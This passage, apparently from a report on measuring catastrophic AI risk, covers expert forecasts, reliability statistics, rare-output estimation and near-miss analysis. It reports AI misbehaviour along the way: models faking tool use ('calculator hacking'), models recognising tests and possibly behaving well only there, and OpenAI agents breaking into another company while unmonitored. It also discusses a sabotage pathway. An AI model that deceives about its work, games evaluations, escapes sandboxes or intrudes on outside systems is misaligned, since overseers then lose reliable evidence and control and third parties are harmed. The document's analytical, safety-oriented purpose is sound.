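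*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports higher numbers from another large survey. In late 2025, 272 experts answered questions over three rounds and saw one another's reasons between rounds. Assuming no new safeguards, they gave an average probability of at least 10% for a catastrophe within five years from each of 18 of the 24 types of risk. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. With "pragmatic" safeguards, the average was still above 5% for all 24 types.

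If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% probability, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 85%. That figure is too high because the risks overlap. The definition of catastrophe was also very broad, including a million deaths, $100 billion in losses (less than Hurricane Katrina caused) and harms such as a global collapse of democracy. The response format may also have affected the estimates. Experts divided their probability among five levels of severity, so someone who had no idea and divided it evenly would give catastrophe 20%. Saeri and colleagues caution that the figures express beliefs, and that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk across the 10% threshold.

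The study's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, states that a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years would be "intolerable" under most risk frameworks. That is right for a million deaths but less clear for a financial loss, because the familiar limits for reactors, aircraft and industrial sites concern deaths and injuries.

### What a personal estimate means per year

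In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on making AI systems share human values, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade above 10%. At a constant rate, that means more than about 1.05% a year. But the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* gives the period as "within the next decade" in the article and "this decade" in its summary. If the deadline were the end of 2030, the annual figure would be more than about 2.4%.

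The rate is also unlikely to be constant. Stuart Russell told AFP, in the report carried by Gulf News, that fears of extinction are not about current AI systems, and that misuse by people is the greater risk for the next year or two. If there were no extinction risk for three years, a 10% risk over the decade would mean an average of 1.5% a year for the remaining seven. An annual limit of 1.2% would then permit AI development at first and forbid it later, whereas the same 10% risk spread evenly over the decade would stay under the limit every year.

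*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) converts tournament forecasts for 2100 into yearly rates by assuming a constant annual probability. For the superforecasters' estimate of extinction by AI, this gives about one in 20,000 a year. But their separate answers for 2030, 2050 and 2100 imply roughly one in eight million a year until 2030, one in 67,000 from then until 2050, and one in 14,000 afterwards. A regulator who applied that constant rate to 2027 would overstate the risk the superforecasters' answers imply for that year by a factor of about 400.

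Some warnings can't be converted into annual probabilities because they include neither a probability nor a date. For example, Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

### Why the forecasts are hard to check

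A scoring rule rewards forecasters for giving high probabilities to what happens, so forecasts can't be scored until outcomes are known. Suppose one forecaster puts the annual risk of an epidemic at 0.3% and another puts it at 1.5%. A year without an epidemic is more likely under the lower estimate by a factor of 0.997/0.985, or about 1.012. It would take almost 250 such years for the evidence to favour the lower estimate by 20 to 1.

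For its long-range questions, the tournament therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say. Participants with the best scores gave lower estimates of the risk. The top-scoring fifth of the AI experts, only five people, had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for all the AI experts. Superforecasters scored higher than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and Hadshar points out that they are a small social group who have often discussed forecasting together. A high score on these questions is weak evidence that someone can predict what AI will do.

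Estimates of small probabilities also depend heavily on how the question is asked. College graduates who answered in percentages gave a median estimate of 2% for extinction caused by AI by 2100. The institute later showed people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. The institute changed the examples and the format together, so it is unclear which mattered more.

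In a comment on the institute's announcement, one of its employees thought the effect was probably smaller for the tournament's participants, because the experts already had opinions and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but an effect a thousand times smaller would still divide an estimate by 600, enough to move many forecasts across a limit.

Expert forecasts may be too high. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* reviews experiments in which people overestimated rare events and avoided answers near 0 or 100%, and notes that averaging their forecasts can preserve the error. The institute's *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* describes a less predictable bias, in which people often treat a tiny probability as zero until someone asks about it and then give it too much weight.

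The forecasts also depend on who takes part. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement strongly interested in preventing extinction, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. People who find the subject absurd are unlikely to spend months on it. Public statements have a similar problem, and sceptics quoted by Gulf News suspect that AI companies benefit from warnings that make their products sound powerful.

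Forecasters may disagree about which AI systems will exist rather than how dangerous they would be. After the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 assuming that AI able to replace human labour arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. In the 2026 panel, the estimates for 2030 under slow and rapid progress differ by a factor of more than twelve.

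### Questions that can be scored

Forecasters also make short-term predictions, which can be checked against what happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to be settled. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened in July of that year. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend.

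The institute hoped to use short-term accuracy to decide whose long-term estimates to trust. So far it can't, because the most accurate forecasters were about as worried about extinction as the rest.

Conditional forecasts are more directly useful to a regulator. Parry and colleagues asked participants to suppose that a repeat of the laboratory trial in 2026 found a 25% success rate with AI and 5% without. Their median estimate of the risk of an outbreak rose to 0.7%. Anyone can run that trial to see whether the condition holds, and forecasters who committed to an estimate in advance will find it harder to explain the result away. However, only the prediction about the trial can be scored, and the step from a 25% success rate to a 0.7% risk of an outbreak remains a matter of judgement.

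The errors in the biological studies also went in opposite directions, so no single correction would fix both. Forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on the virology test and overestimated how much it would help novices in the laboratory.

Short-term questions can still show quickly when a panel's view of AI is out of date. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR had already measured 3.1 hours on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. The institute has also proposed that people who disagree about extinction agree in advance on near-term questions whose answers would change their minds.

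### Combining estimates that disagree

A regulator would face a far wider range of forecasts than the medians suggest. In the later biological survey, a quarter of the participants put the probability of the outbreak in 2028 at 0.005% or less, and a quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times higher. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* converts the tournament's answers on extinction by AI into annual risks. Among the answers above zero, the 5th percentile is about 1.2×10⁻⁸ a year. The 95th percentile was 37% by 2100, or about 0.6% a year, roughly half a million times higher. Hardly anyone who gave a number above zero put the risk at or below 10⁻⁸ a year, the looser of Russell's figures for the limit.

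Any method of reducing such answers to one number involves a choice about the extremes. Take three forecasters who answer 0.005%, 0.3% and 1%, and suppose that a fourth then joins them and answers zero:

| Method | Three forecasters | With the fourth |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.44% | 0.33% |
| Median | 0.30% | 0.15% |
| Geometric mean | 0.11% | 0% |

As with a calculated risk, a few very high values can determine the mean, while the median does not depend on how extreme the other answers are. In the tournament, medians were considerably more accurate than individual forecasters, but this was shown only for questions with known outcomes. The geometric mean gives equal weight to each factor of ten, but a single zero makes the result zero. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* avoids this by leaving out the zeros, which removes the most sceptical participants. It also uses the geometric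 mean of the odds, which is almost the same as that of the probabilities when they are this small.

A regulator could give more weight to forecasters with better records. The 15 people who best predicted the laboratory trial had a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for everyone, so in that case weighting would have made little difference. A regulator could also let forecasters see the evidence and each other's answers before they decide. Parry and colleagues found that the range of answers narrowed considerably after forecasters did this, although people can converge on a wrong answer.

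Whoever selects the panel can also affect the result. If the limit is 0.2% a year and the agreed method is to take the median, the model would be stopped with the three forecasters in the example but allowed if the fourth were added.

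## How much can testing and accident-free use prove?

Forecasters have no count of past AI catastrophes, but developers have records of tests their models have passed and of years of use without disaster. How much such a record proves depends mainly on its length.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a tester runs a system n times without a failure, and that each run independently has the same probability p of failing. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. It shrinks as p rises, and at some value of p it reaches 5%:

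(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate p is about 3/n, a formula statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 such runs, the bound is 1%. This means that if p were above 1%, 300 runs without a failure would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring, which is not the same as a 95% chance that p is below 1%. The 99% bound is about 4.6/n, and a single failure among the n runs raises the 95% bound to about 4.7/n.

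The same reasoning applies to rates over time. If a system runs for T years without an accident, the upper bound on its hazard rate is 3/T per year. Showing that the rate is below 10⁻⁴ a year therefore takes 30,000 accident-free system-years, and showing that it is below 10⁻⁶ takes three million.

Ten AI developers that operate for one year without a catastrophe accumulate only ten developer-years, so the upper bound is 0.3 catastrophes per developer-year, or three a year for the ten together. Even if the industry had not changed since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, four years without a catastrophe would still leave an upper bound of 0.75 catastrophes a year for the whole industry, which is an annual probability of 53%.

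Counting in smaller units, such as queries, doesn't tighten the annual bound. A developer whose model answers 100 billion queries in a year without a catastrophe can claim a bound of only 3×10⁻¹¹ per query. But if the model answers another 100 billion queries the next year, the bound for that year is still three expected catastrophes.

### Software and driverless cars

Aviation engineers ran into this problem when computers began to fly aircraft. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a program that may fail with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour flight. A program at that limit would run for an average of about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. If testers ran 10,000 copies at once, they would wait 114 years on average to see one failure, and one failure is too few to estimate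 the rate well.

Engineers can try to save time by fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers removed the first bug and on 0.08% after they removed the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after they removed 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

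They found one theoretical exception, a system that rarely receives inputs in service but that engineers can test quickly. If it handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls to 1.3 years. Language models partly fit this description, because developers can run many copies at once on stored questions. That speeds up tests of what a model writes, but not of what people then do with it.

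*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why debugging brings diminishing returns. The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so engineers remove them first. The remaining faults take longer to find, and removing them improves the program less. In one command and control system studied in the paper, the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse it might be than the one repaired.

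A rate of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Littlewood and Strigini considered this a reasonable requirement but concluded that nobody could demonstrate such rates for complex software. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronics, still recommends statistical testing but recognises the same difficulty.

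In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied the same arithmetic to driverless cars. Traffic in the United States killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that they are no deadlier, driverless cars would need to cover

3 ÷ (1.09×10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, because that precision requires about 96 deaths. A large enough fleet can eventually drive that far. AI developers can't accumulate three million developer-years in any comparable way.

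### How prior evidence can shorten the test

The rule of three uses only the test record. A Bayesian analyst starts with a probability distribution over possible failure rates, based on the system's design and experience with similar systems, then updates it as accident-free time accumulates. If the starting evidence is strong, much less testing is needed, but few engineers can justify a complete distribution.

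*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains conservative Bayesian inference, in which engineers state only the beliefs they can defend. The method then finds the distribution that gives the most pessimistic result among all those that fit these beliefs.

Suppose a regulator wants 95% confidence that a system's catastrophe rate is below 10⁻⁴ a year, and engineers are already 90% confident that it is at or below 10⁻⁵. The accident-free time needed depends on how dangerous the system would be if the engineers are wrong, which they have not stated. If it would cause a catastrophe every ten years on average, 7.5 accident-free years are enough, because more than half of such systems would have caused one by then. If its rate would be just above the regulator's limit, reaching 95% confidence takes about 8,300 accident-free years.

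The conservative method uses the second assumption. Let L be the limit and θ the engineers' initial confidence that the rate is at or below some lower value ε. If θ is below 95%, the accident-free time they need is

T = ln[0.95(1 − θ) ÷ 0.05θ] ÷ (L − ε)

With θ at 90%, this cuts the rule of three's 30,000 years by almost three-quarters. With θ at 50%, it gives about 33,000 years, so weak prior evidence doesn't shorten the time needed. For an AI model, the 90% would have to come mostly from an argument about its design, abilities and safeguards, and the engineers would have to allow for the chance that this argument is wrong.

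A developer can also limit the harm while it collects evidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company deploys self-driving cars in stages and relies on safe operation at each stage to justify the next. An AI developer could similarly offer a model to a few users first. This works for failures that appear quickly, but not for slow ones, such as someone using the model to build a weapon over three years.

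### Predicting how often a model misbehaves

Developers can measure ordinary misbehaviour much more easily than catastrophes. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe a method they used at OpenAI. They take conversations that users had with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then counts how often the replies fall into categories such as deceiving the user about tool use.

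Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates they measured after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming every rate would stay the same, although they were better for behaviours whose rates changed substantially.

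A simulation of one million conversations provides little evidence about very rare events. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in it.

Users may also encounter a kind of failure that never appeared in testing. A formula published in 1953 estimates how likely this is from the number of kinds of failure that testers have seen exactly once. If 20 kinds have each appeared exactly once in 1,000 sessions, the chance that the next session will show a new kind is about 2%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into an upper bound that testers can check after every session, and they can stop testing once it is low enough.

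Li and colleagues' method needed about 3,000 sessions on average to show that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%, using records of AI agents writing software that contained 538 kinds of failure. By the rule of three, a target of 10⁻⁴ would take about 30,000 sessions even if none of them failed. The method's bound gives the same weight to a harmless new failure as to a disastrous one. It is valid because each discovery can only reduce the chance that the next failure is new. If that chance could change arbitrarily between trials, Li and colleagues write, the problem would be "hopeless", because past results would provide no information about future ones.

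### Estimating outputs too rare to observe

Researchers can sometimes estimate the probability of an output without waiting for it to occur by chance. The usual technique is importance sampling. Suppose a model produces a dangerous answer to one in a million ordinary inputs. A tester draws inputs from a different distribution, in which the inputs that trigger this answer are 10,000 times more common, and sees it ten times in 1,000 trials. Each case counts for only 1/10,000, so the estimate is

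(10 ÷ 1,000) × (1 ÷ 10,000) = 10⁻⁶

Direct sampling would need millions of trials for a comparable estimate.

Wu and Hilton tested this on three very small language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). Their target outputs were single tokens (words or parts of words) with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They measured these probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs, too few to see most of the targets even once.

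Wu and Hilton compared importance sampling with a second approach, which fits a distribution to the model's internal activity and extrapolates to the rare output. Both did better than direct sampling, and importance sampling did best. But importance sampling has to find inputs that trigger the output. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, which turns an input into a scrambled code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen code, though the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

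When the search fails, importance sampling can return an estimate of exactly zero, which would pass any limit. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that the best method depends on whether underestimating or overestimating is worse. If underestimating is much worse, Wu and Hilton's extrapolation method can be preferable because it tends to overestimate. If both errors matter equally, a newer method that searches the model's internal activity often does better.

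These experiments involve artificial inputs and single tokens. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) studied full answers to 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, answered 1.6% of them harmfully when it always chose its most likely next word. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. They then altered the models' internal activity to make harmful answers more common and corrected their estimates for the change. These estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. However, innocuous changes to a request's wording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

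The choice of inputs matters just as much for larger models. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, give extremely long answers to artificially generated prompts. The researchers warn that these probabilities depend on how they generated the prompts and don't estimate how often users would see such answers.

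### From a thousand queries to a billion

A developer can test thousands of queries before release, while users may send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to estimate the risk at that larger scale using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to predict floods larger than any on record. For each query, they measure the probability that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour, even if it usually refuses. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries.

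Let Q(n) be the probability of producing harmful output that only one query in n exceeds. "Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" finds that −ln Q(n) tends to follow a power law, so it shrinks by roughly the same proportion each time n grows tenfold. Suppose Q(100) is 10⁻⁶ and Q(1,000) is 10⁻⁵. Then −ln Q falls by one-sixth, from 13.8 to 11.5. A billion queries is six more tenfold increases, which would reduce −ln Q to 3.86, so the most dangerous query would produce harmful output about 2% of the time. If Q(100) had been measured as 2×10⁻⁶ instead, the forecast would be 0.5%, so a small difference in a test can change the forecast fourfold.

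Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted the curve to the ten highest probabilities in samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, then predicted the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time.

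Most of these tests measured the chance that a model would produce one specific sentence with dangerous instructions, so they missed other ways of giving the same information. The largest extrapolation was about a thousandfold, while going from a thousand queries to a billion requires a millionfold extrapolation. Jones and colleagues also assumed that later queries come from the same source as the test queries, but real attackers learn which requests work and change their approach.

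### A rare output is not yet a catastrophe

Even a perfect estimate of a dangerous output's probability covers only one step towards harm. Suppose people planning an attack send a model 10,000 relevant queries a year, each with a one in a million chance of getting usable instructions. They will get such instructions about once a century. If one in a thousand recipients then carries out a successful attack, the annual risk is

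10⁴ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁵

Testing can measure the second factor, but the first and third depend on the attackers.

The calculation leaves out attackers who combine many individually harmless answers. And if an AI agent causes harm through hundreds of small actions, there may be no single output whose probability testers could estimate. Rare-output methods are therefore most useful for estimating one input to a larger risk model, or for checking whether a safeguard has made a known behaviour rarer.

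### Models that recognise a test

All of these methods assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. A model that can distinguish the two might behave well only in situations it classifies as tests. It could do this because training rewarded good behaviour in test-like situations, or because it has a goal that developers would remove if they noticed it.

Models can often recognise a test easily. In the OpenAI study, GPT-5.2 read transcripts of its own earlier work and judged whether each came from a test. It labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from every type of traditional test as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real conversations. It relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. It labelled replies in simulated conversations as tests about as rarely as real ones, because the simulations began with real users' messages.

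A model that can recognise tests doesn't necessarily behave differently in them, but if it does, most of the test record may not be evidence of how it behaves in use. Suppose a model recognises 99% of tests and always behaves well in those. Only 30,000 of three million clean tests are then evidence of its behaviour in use, so the bound rises from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴. If it recognises every test, the tests provide no bound.

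Real use avoids some of this problem, but a model could behave well for years because it never had a good opportunity to misbehave. Wu and Hilton suggest applying rare-output methods to an input distribution broad enough to give at least a tiny probability to any situation the model might meet. No method is yet accurate enough to do this for a large model.

### Learning from near misses

Nuclear regulators get more information from their records by studying events that could have led to accidents. The NRC's precursor programme, which began in 1979, examines equipment failures and other events at American reactors. For each event, analysts mark any failed parts as failed in the plant's risk model and calculate the probability that core damage would have followed. They class the event as a precursor if that probability is at least 10⁻⁶, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 10⁻³.

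In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a cavity through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. Nothing had burst, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission put the probability of core damage at about six in 1,000.

Adding up these probabilities and dividing by the time observed gives an estimate of the accident rate:

rate ≈ (p₁ + p₂ + …) ÷ T

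Suppose 100 reactor-years pass with no core damage but two precursors, which had probabilities of 10⁻³ and 3×10⁻³ of leading to core damage. Adding these probabilities and dividing by 100 gives an estimate of 4×10⁻⁵ per reactor-year. The rule of three could show only that the rate is below 3×10⁻². The precursor estimate is much more informative, but it relies on the risk model's probabilities.

Near misses are also useful without any calculation. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, and operators misread the situation and shut off emergency cooling water. The reactor was at low power, and they closed a backup valve in time. Eighteen months later, the same combination of fault and mistake melted part of the core at Three Mile Island, where nobody had told the operators about the earlier event.

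AI developers have now had near misses too. According to the L.A. Times, about 700 AI agents at OpenAI hacked into another company in the summer of 2026 while trying to solve a problem. The incident grew out of a test of how far AI would go to solve one, and it was apparently the break-in at Hugging Face that led OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules. The newspaper also reports that such loss-of-control incidents rose sharply during the year.

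A precursor analysis would identify what else would have had to go wrong for people to die. Suppose that agents escape from test environments ten times a year across the industry, that one escape in five reaches an outside system, and that one such intrusion in 10,000 leads to a catastrophe. The annual risk would then be 2×10⁻⁴. Developers could get the first two figures by counting, but they would have to guess the third, because no AI company has an equivalent of the NRC's plant models. If they guessed one in a million instead, the annual risk would be 2×10⁻⁶.

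Incident counts are also hard to interpret. Seven hundred agents acting together count as one incident, and one incident in a year is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about one in 40 years to more than five a year. A rising count could mean that agents have become harder to control, or that companies are running more agents and reporting a larger share of incidents. The American state laws will produce more reports of critical safety incidents, but they do not require developers to publish the hours of agent work needed to calculate a rate.

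The incidents are most informative about individual safeguards. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, so a risk model that assumed working monitoring would have been wrong at that step. Investigators could also record how long each escape lasted and whether a person or an automated system noticed it.

### What survivors can't observe

People can never find their own extinction in the historical record, so Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the collider's safety case for this bias. Philosophers disagree on how much humanity's survival so far proves about the risk of extinction.

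If the risk of extinction had been 1% a year for a century, humanity would have had about a 37% chance of surviving, compared with 100% if the risk had been zero. By ordinary reasoning, survival therefore favours the zero-risk hypothesis by a factor of 2.7. Some argue that it favours neither hypothesis, because only survivors can examine the record, so they were certain to find survival in either case.

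Defenders of the ordinary reasoning can cite a story by the philosopher John Leslie in which all fifty marksmen in a firing squad miss their prisoner. The prisoner could not have observed being killed, but should still suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose. One reply is that the prisoner already existed before the shots, while nobody alive today would exist if an asteroid had wiped out humanity's ancestors. On that view, selection distorts evidence about ancient dangers more than evidence about recent ones.

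AI is a recent danger, and most people who use it were born before it existed, so they are closer to the prisoner's position. The dispute also makes little practical difference because the record is so short. Even by ordinary reasoning, four years of survival favour zero risk over a 1% annual risk by a factor of only 1.04. The problem hardly arises for catastrophes that leave most people alive, since many survivors could record them.

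## Does evidence about one model carry over to the next?

A clean record is evidence about the system that produced it, under the conditions in which people used it. A developer may replace a model before its record is a year old. Even an unchanged model can become more dangerous, for example when its developer connects it to new tools or someone publishes a way around its safeguards.

### What makes the rate change

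An analyst can write the hazard rate as a sum over the pathways that lead to a catastrophe:

λ = Σ (opportunities per year × chance of a harmful attempt × chance of success × share not stopped)

The chance of success is the chance that an attempt ends in catastrophe if no safeguard stops it. Here is an invented model with two pathways:

| Pathway | Opportunities per year | Chance of a harmful attempt | Chance of success | Share not stopped | Rate per year |
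|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user plans an attack | 10⁷ users | 10⁻⁶ | 5×10⁻⁶ | 1% | 5×10⁻⁷ |
| An AI agent sabotages its developer | 10⁸ tasks | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ | 5% | 5×10⁻⁷ |

The total rate is 10⁻⁶ a year. A new training run mainly changes the chance that an attempt at harm succeeds, because a more capable model gives attackers better help and is better at sabotage itself. Training can also change how often an agent attempts harm and how easily it avoids monitoring. Deployment decisions change the number of users and tasks, the tools and independence that agents have, and the safeguards around them. The rate also changes with the outside world, as laboratory equipment gets cheaper, terrorist groups form or collapse, and hospitals and software companies improve their defences.

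Suppose this model stays the same, but its user base doubles and a new jailbreak raises the share of attack requests that get through from 1% to 5%. The developer also gives its agents access to more of its computer systems, which triples their chance of successful sabotage. The annual probability rises to 5×10⁻⁶ for the misuse pathway and 1.5×10⁻⁶ for the sabotage pathway. The total is 6.5 times the old estimate.

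Some of the old evidence still applies after such changes. If the number of users doubles, for example, the assessor can keep the result of a laboratory trial that measured how much the model helps novices, and update the user count. Retraining is harder to handle this way because it can change several factors on every pathway at once and open pathways that the previous model was too weak to use.

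### A rate that triples with each generation

Suppose a developer's model has a rate of 10⁻⁶ a year, a hundredth of a limit of 10⁻⁴. Every six months a new generation replaces it, with three times the rate of the one before:

| Time since the first release | Rate of the model then entering use | Probability of a catastrophe so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻⁶ a year | 0 |
| 1 year | 9×10⁻⁶ a year | 2×10⁻⁶ |
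| 2 years | 8.1×10⁻⁵ a year | 2×10⁻⁵ |
| 3 years | 7.3×10⁻⁴ a year | 1.8×10⁻⁴ |

The cumulative probability for the three years is half a year at each of six rates:

0.5 × 10⁻⁶ × (1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243) ≈ 1.8×10⁻⁴

Two-thirds of the three-year risk comes from the last six months. The model released after two and a half years is the first to exceed the limit. An assessor who kept using the original estimate would put the three-year risk at 3×10⁻⁶, about 60 times too low. The assessor would not see the error in the developer's record, since the developer would still have a 99.98% chance of getting through the three years without a catastrophe.

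The growth factor matters more here than a moderate error in the starting estimate. If the rate doubled with each generation instead of tripling, it would be 6.4×10⁻⁵ after three years. If it quadrupled, it would be 4.1×10⁻³, which is 64 times higher.

Better safeguards could keep the rate flat, and the cumulative probability would then be only 3×10⁻⁶. But the safeguards would have to improve as fast as the models became more dangerous. If 1% of harmful attempts get past the first model's safeguards, only about 0.0014% may get past the seventh's. By the rule of three, testers can verify that no more than 1% get through if the safeguards block all of 300 attempts, but they would need nearly 220,000 blocked attempts to verify the lower rate.

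### When does an old system's record count?

Engineers often replace a safety system, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown system, with one they believe is better. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference to calculate how much evidence the old system's record provides about the new one's reliability.

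Let p be the old system's known probability of failing when a demand arises, and let c be the assessor's confidence that the new system is no worse. If nobody has tested the new system, the highest average failure probability consistent with these beliefs is

1 − c × (1 − p)

If p is 0.1% and c is 90%, the result is about 10%, a hundred times the old system's failure probability. The formula allows for the possibility that a worse system would fail every time. Even complete confidence that the new system is no worse would only lower the result to 0.1%, because the new system could still be as likely to fail as the old one.

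Testing the new system quickly removes the most extreme possibilities. In one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails at most 0.1% of the time and 90% sure that the new one is no worse:

| Tests of the new system, all without failure | Worst-case average failure probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11% |
| 10 | 0.51% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% |
| 10,000 | 0.100% |

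More tests cannot bring the figure below 0.1%, the bound on the old system. To get lower, the assessor needs a stronger belief about the old system, such as a 50% chance that it has no faults. With that belief, ten thousand clean tests of the new system bring the figure down to about 0.004%. Such a belief may be reasonable for simple shutdown software, but it would be much harder to defend for a language model that answers questions on every subject. If the evidence shows only that an AI model's annual risk is below 10⁻⁴, calling its successor "no worse" doesn't establish that the successor meets a limit of 10⁻⁵.

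Littlewood and colleagues also warn that it is too optimistic to apply the probability distribution for the old system's failure rate to the new system and update it with test results, even if the assessor is certain that the new system is better. If the old system might have been terrible, the improvement could have made it mediocre. A few tests would expose a terrible system, but a mediocre one would pass most of them, so a clean test record is less reassuring for the new system than it would have been for the old one. In one of the paper's examples, the worst-case average failure rate after 100,000 clean tests is 2.6×10⁻⁵, while the method would give about 9×10⁻⁶.

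### Reasons to believe that a new version is no worse

The strength of the evidence then depends on why the assessor believes the new system is better. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) compares several kinds of evidence for that belief. Adding an independent safety monitor to an unchanged system is among the strongest, because the new system should then fail only where the old one also failed. Removing known defects is also good evidence, but repairs sometimes introduce new faults. If engineers built the new system from scratch with better methods, the evidence is about systems built that way in general, and this one could be unusually poor.

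A developer that adds a filter to an existing AI model is like the engineers who add a monitor, while one that trains a new model is closer to the engineers who start again. Those engineers usually design the replacement to do the same job with fewer failures, but AI developers want the next model to do more. Without safeguards, a more capable model is likely to pose a greater risk of misuse, so the "no worse" claim has to be about the model and its safeguards together.

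Under the electronics safety standard IEC 61508, past use counts as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. Salako and colleagues suggest that this may be too strict, because small changes rarely make a system radically less reliable. Their argument supports counting most of the evidence after a minor correction, but only weakly supports doing so after a training run that developers hope will produce abilities no earlier model had.

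METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a case in which an assessment of one AI model carried over to the next. Anthropic had argued that its model Claude Opus 4 posed very little risk of sabotage that would contribute to a later catastrophe, and that the same conclusion applied to later models within a stated scope. METR agreed with both claims, and agreed that the next version, Opus 4.1, was within that scope.

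One of the report's main arguments was that Opus 4 was unreliable on highly complex tasks, especially those requiring more than tens of minutes of independent work. A successor can undermine that argument just by becoming more useful. The public also could not fully check the comparison, because Anthropic withheld technical details about how much computation it had used to train Opus 4 and how Opus 4.1 differed. METR saw these details and considered the redactions appropriate, but said they were the only redactions that mattered to its assessment of the report's claims.

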